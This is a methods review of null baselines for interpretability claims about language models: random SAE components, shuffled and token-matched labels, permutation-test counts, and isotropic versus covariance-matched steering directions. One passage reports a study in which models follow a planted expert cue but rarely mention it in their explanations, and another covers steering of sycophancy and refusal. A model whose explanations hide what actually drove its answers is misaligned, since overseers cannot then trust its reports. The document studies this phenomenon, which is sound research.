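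The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a learned component of length 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can raise a decoder direction's alignment with something useful from about 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature, but an alignment of 0.6 could be enough to score well.

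Their stricter settings partly address this concern. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned component can't exceed 0.31. Variance explained fell to 69.1%, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681. Decoder directions therefore don't have to move far from random ones to reach these two scores.

Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that changed nothing would average about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the intended fact but preserve all the others. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. Editing barely worked for any of them, so their similar scores are uninformative. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the do-nothing level and the frozen decoder scored 0.05 above it.

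An SAE may represent a concept with several features together, which tests of single features would miss. To address this objection, Korznikov and colleagues trained probes on the five most predictive features. The best baseline was only 3.0–7.9% less accurate than the trained SAE, though the gap is proportionally larger after subtracting chance accuracy. At layer 12, the trained SAE reached 0.849 and the best baseline 0.797, so the baseline achieved 85% of the SAE's gain over guessing. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

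They also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with firing rates meant to span a realistic range. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering only a small set of common features.

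The frozen encoder is the most relevant of these baselines for comparing feature counts between two sets of inputs. It keeps the real activations and their norms but replaces each feature's learned activation conditions with random ones. If long questions also activate more distinct features under a random encoder, the researcher can't attribute the whole increase to learned concepts. The frozen decoder is less useful here because its trained encoder can still respond to meaningful properties of the text.

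### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used randomised labels to test probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

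Keeping a word's random label the same across all its occurrences makes the null stricter. A probe trained on thousands of occurrences of "the" can easily learn its label, so the control task also rewards memorising frequent words. If researchers instead shuffled the labels of individual occurrences, memorising words would not help with the control task. Control accuracy would fall to chance, and a probe that had only memorised words in the real task would pass the test.

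In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used several nulls that preserve token properties. They studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token and turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. They trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from these rows. In Pythia-160M, the probes' median accuracy rose from 0.499 before the model was trained to 0.874 at the end of its training, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

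Three controls addressed the possibility that animal names might differ from other words in frequency, length or the norm of their rows. The first was a probe that received only these properties, together with the token's spacing and type. It predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 the probes on the rows had higher median accuracy. The second control replaced the words in a category with matched random tokens. The third shuffled the category labels only among tokens with similar properties.

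By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both the second and third nulls, and by step 1,000 all of them did. If the rows encoded none of the categories, about two of the 35 would exceed the 95th percentile of each null by chance. Frequency, length and norm therefore don't explain the result. Related forms of a word explain a little of it, since the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841 when He and colleagues kept forms such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same half of the data.

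### How many shuffles a test needs

A permutation test compares the real result with the results of shuffled labellings. If B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as high as the real labelling, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The real labelling is one of the possible arrangements, so it belongs in both counts. If the labels mean nothing, the real labelling is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. With 20 shuffles, it has a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one shuffle scores higher, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. Twenty shuffles are therefore just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, but they can't produce a p-value much below it.

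He et al. used 200 random shifts in time to test whether several kinds of change in the unembedding matrix cluster in one period of training. They reported p = 0.005 for two of the Pythia models. This is the smallest p-value that 200 shifts can produce (1/201), so the true p-values could be far smaller.

Running more tests requires more shuffles. A standard correction for 35 tests divides the 0.05 significance threshold by 35, which gives 1/700, and a test needs at least 699 shuffles to produce a p-value that low. With one test for each feature in a dictionary of 32,768, the minimum rises to about 655,000 shuffles.

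### Judging the best of many features

Comparing the top-ranked feature with the largest value from each shuffle solves this problem with fewer shuffles. Suppose none of 32,768 features really differs between easy and hard questions, and each feature's difference, in units of its standard error, follows an independent normal distribution. About 1,640 features would exceed 1.64, the one-sided threshold for a single feature. The largest difference would typically be about 4.1, even though a feature chosen in advance would have a probability of only 0.00002 of reaching that value.

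In each shuffle, the researcher should therefore recompute every feature's difference and record the maximum. Only 5% of these maxima would exceed about 4.7, so the top-ranked feature has to exceed that value instead of 1.64. With this method, 200 shuffles are enough to test the top-ranked feature at the 5% level.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used such a null, with 200 shuffles, when looking for features that distinguish a model's answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, from its recipes and repair instructions.

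Their null accounts for selecting the best feature, but not for other differences between the groups. They shuffled answers freely, which mixes topics and lengths as well as introspection, so a feature that responds to cooking could easily beat the null. Qwen's 4,000 answers also came from only 40 prompts, so they are not independent. Keeping the 100 answers to each prompt together when shuffling would be a stricter test.

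They also compared raw differences in mean activation. A few features with very large values can then set the maximum, so a reliable feature with small values is unlikely to pass. Dividing each difference by its standard error would avoid this, though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standardising inflated the statistic in their data.

### Random directions of the same length

In a steering experiment, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations and measures how the output changes. Any large enough vector will change the output, so the usual control is a random vector with the same norm. The researcher must still choose which distribution to draw the random vector's direction from.

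An isotropic random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. A covariance-matched random vector is drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so it tends to point along directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose activations have 100 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in each of the others. On average, the first coordinate accounts for 1% of an isotropic vector's squared length and about a third of a covariance-matched vector's. If both vectors have length 10, the isotropic one typically moves the first coordinate by about 1 and the covariance-matched one by about 6. If later layers depend mainly on that coordinate, the covariance-matched vector will have a much larger effect at the same norm.

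The choice of random direction changed the interpretation of a finding about SAE errors. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result and then repeated the test with covariance-matched directions. These generally had an effect closer to that of the SAE's errors. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly equal for SAEs with different numbers of active features.

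The SAE errors at layer 6 therefore aren't unusually harmful compared with random directions that match the covariance of real activations. The two had less similar effects at some other layers, so the original claim may still hold in part. SAE features also look less distinctive against this baseline. All the feature directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic random directions, but whether they had more effect than covariance-matched ones depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

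Lee and Heimersheim also corrected an earlier baseline that moved an activation towards another activation. That move subtracts part of the original vector, so a step of the same length turns the activation further. For example, if two perpendicular activations both have length 10, moving the first 10 units towards the second turns it by 67 degrees, while moving it 10 units parallel to the second turns it by 45 degrees. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two other random activations, which doesn't systematically subtract the original.

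Massive activations could distort a covariance-matched baseline. In GPT-2's middle layer, a single direction accounts for almost all the variance when the first token is included, so most covariance-matched vectors would point along it. Lee and Heimersheim don't mention excluding first tokens. But they also used differences between pairs of real activations, most of which would not involve a first token, and got nearly the same result.

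Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B together, and recipes and repair instructions turned into placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions. With random directions that changed the activations' norm and angle by about the same amount, this happened in 6 of 2,400 completions, but the variety of the model's vocabulary still fell by a third. The comparison shows that the placeholder effect depends on direction. However, the random directions were isotropic, and covariance-matched ones might produce placeholder text more often.

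### When beating random directions isn't enough

An intervention can have a larger effect than a random control without removing the information it targets. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a probe used to read bracket nesting depth from a small transformer's activations. The transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy on the task, while deleting random directions with similar variance had almost no effect. A new probe trained on the edited activations was as accurate as the original, so the depth was still readable from other directions. The drop in accuracy shows that the model is sensitive to the deleted direction, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without the depth information.

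Jiang then deleted directions one at a time until no linear probe could beat chance. This removed 71% and 89% of the relative accuracy of two pretrained models, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension removed less than 3%. Matching the dimension is essential because deleting a large random subspace also does harm. In the bracket task, damage from random deletions began to rise after about 32 directions.

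### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

The procedure used to fit a direction to data may favour directions that affect the output even when the labels are meaningless. A random vector doesn't control for this. A stricter control runs the same procedure on shuffled labels and scales the resulting direction to the same length as the original.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used both controls to study whether models reuse the cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. In multiple-choice questions, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

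In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that recovered which option the sentence had named, and changed the model's activations along it during the explanation. With all three seeds, this had a larger effect than a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect with edits of similar size, so at most 24–39% of the effect depended on the option that the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the result leaves open whether the model reuses the cue.

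A shuffled direction can also contain some of the real signal. Suppose a researcher averages the differences between 900 pairs of contrasting examples, and each difference is a shared vector of length 1 plus random noise of length 2. The average keeps the shared vector at length 1 and reduces the noise to about 0.07. Randomly swapping the two examples within each pair shrinks the shared vector to about 0.03 and leaves the noise at about 0.07. The shuffled direction then typically has a cosine of about 0.45 or −0.45 with the real one, with either sign equally likely. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce this overlap, because both parts shrink at the same rate. Once scaled back to the original length, a single shuffled direction can therefore reproduce or reverse much of the real effect, so researchers need to average the signed effect over many shuffles.

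Real and shuffled directions of equal length can still produce edits of different sizes. If an intervention replaces an activation's value along a direction, the size of the edit depends on the old value, which can differ between the two directions. In a fourth model, one of Eftekharizadeh's results did beat its control, but the two sets of edits differed in size. Changing the named option also changed whether that option agreed with the model's answer, which could also explain the result.

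Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for examples that show a behaviour and examples that show its opposite. All the vectors at a layer had the same norm before Raj applied the chosen strength, which Raj reported relative to the typical activation norm.

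The steering vectors substantially outperformed random vectors of the same norm, vectors fitted to shuffled labels, and vectors matched on side effects. The vectors in the last group change the model's output probabilities on text unrelated to the target behaviour by the same amount as the steering vectors do. Without this control, a researcher could mistake a general disturbance for a specific effect on the behaviour. Outperforming all three controls is strong evidence that the steering vectors contain information about the behaviours.

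It doesn't show that steering is selective. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the drop in accuracy on three standard benchmarks within a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and met the limit on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Some of the chosen settings also damaged abilities that the benchmarks don't cover.

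Raj tested whether adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, whereas Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model uses a particular piece of information when it generates self-explanations. Adding a vector can change behaviour even if the model never uses that direction in the same way without the intervention.

### Adjusting for the size of an intervention

If a researcher can't match the size of two interventions, regression can adjust for the difference. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* examined SAE features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers edited one feature at a time and measured the change in the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one. They compared the selected features with random features that were active on the same kind of input.

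| Tokens edited | Selected features | Random features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.023 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.057 |
| Both sets pooled | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.041 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | −0.083 |

After adjustment for intervention size and context, the difference at the answer options was 0.049 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.084). The differences for the question and for the pooled data were no longer distinguishable from zero. Intervention size therefore doesn't explain the selected features' advantage at the answer options, but the broader claim that they have more influence throughout the question and options isn't secure. At the last token, the selected features had less influence than random ones even before the adjustment.

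The adjustment leaves out decoder norm. An edit moves the activation by the change in the feature's value times its decoder norm, so features with larger decoder norms could still have an advantage.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* also shows how firing rate can affect such comparisons. It adapted another method for finding features related to hallucinations and edited those features at the last token. These edits changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as editing random features. But the features had a median firing rate of 58%, compared with about 0.13% for the random features, and they weren't detectably better at correcting wrong answers. The large effect may therefore reflect their high firing rate more than any connection to hallucination.

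He and colleagues matched random features more closely when they studied how the unembedding matrix separates verbs such as "is" and "are". They kept only pairs of words whose rows had similar norms. Removing the eight most influential features lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487. Accuracy was 0.931 when they instead removed random features with similar decoder norms, similar firing rates and the same sign of influence, so norm and firing rate can't explain why those eight features matter.

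### Matching total influence in an attribution graph

Editing features with more attribution mass should have more effect, whatever the features represent. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested for this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, where they grouped features in Gemma-2-2B's graphs by concept. For example, they suppressed the features for one US state, its capital and one of its cities, amplified those for another state, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital.

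The first control edited as many random features as there were labelled ones, in the same layers. The second edited the most influential features in the graph, using enough of them to match the total influence of the labelled ones. Each of the three methods used the best editing strength found in a search. The comparison also used the best of seven combinations of state, capital and city features, or their equivalents in other tasks, for the labelled features, and the best of three draws for the random features.

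| Task | Labelled features | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

Choosing among combinations favours the labelled features, but seven independent attempts at the influence-matched rate of 4.2% would have only about a 26% chance of producing at least one success. The number of features, their layers and their total influence therefore can't explain these results. The labels identify features that matter for the specific answer, but they don't necessarily show that the model reasons through the intermediate concepts, because some labelled groups directly promote the answer word. On questions about painters, the labelled features succeeded in only 18.9% of cases.

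### Ranking the nulls

No single null is strictest for every kind of claim, since shuffling labels can't test a steering vector's side effects and a random direction can't test a feature count. Within each family, the table lists nulls from least to most demanding. The order for directions is approximate because a side-effect control and a shuffled-label control rule out different explanations.

| Null | Alternative explanation it can rule out | What has failed or weakened against it |
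|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | | |
| Free shuffling | Sampling noise | Little, because differences in length and topic pass |
| Random label for each word | Memorised words | Probes that memorise words |
| Shuffling among similar tokens | The properties used to group the tokens | 2 of the 35 word categories at step 512, none by step 1,000 |
| **Directions** | | |
| Isotropic, same norm | The size of the push | Few published claims |
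| Covariance-matched | Also the usual spread of activations | Unusually harmful SAE errors, at least at layer 6 of GPT-2 |
| Fitted to shuffled labels | Also the fitting procedure | Most of the effect of the expert cue |
| Matched on side effects | General disturbance of the model | None of Raj's overall steering results |
| **SAEs and networks** | | |
| Random SAE parts | Scores that don't need a fully learned dictionary | Interpretability, and editing with the soft-frozen decoder |
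| Random network | Scores that don't need a trained model | Average interpretability scores |

Shuffling labels among inputs of similar length, norm and token frequency is the strongest of these nulls for the input comparisons in the earlier sections. It tests the reported difference directly, and the researcher chooses which nuisance variables it preserves. However, grouping inputs by norm removes part of the effect when norm is a mediator. A random network is the second strongest null, because it preserves length and vocabulary without any grouping but changes the activation norms. Random directions can't test these comparisons, because the comparisons don't involve an intervention.

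Researchers developed the nulls for SAEs and networks mostly to judge interpretability methods, so these nulls test whether a score is high, not whether it differs between two kinds of text. Running the easy and hard questions through a random network and a frozen-encoder SAE would test that difference against the same nulls. None of the studies that introduced these nulls reports such an experiment.
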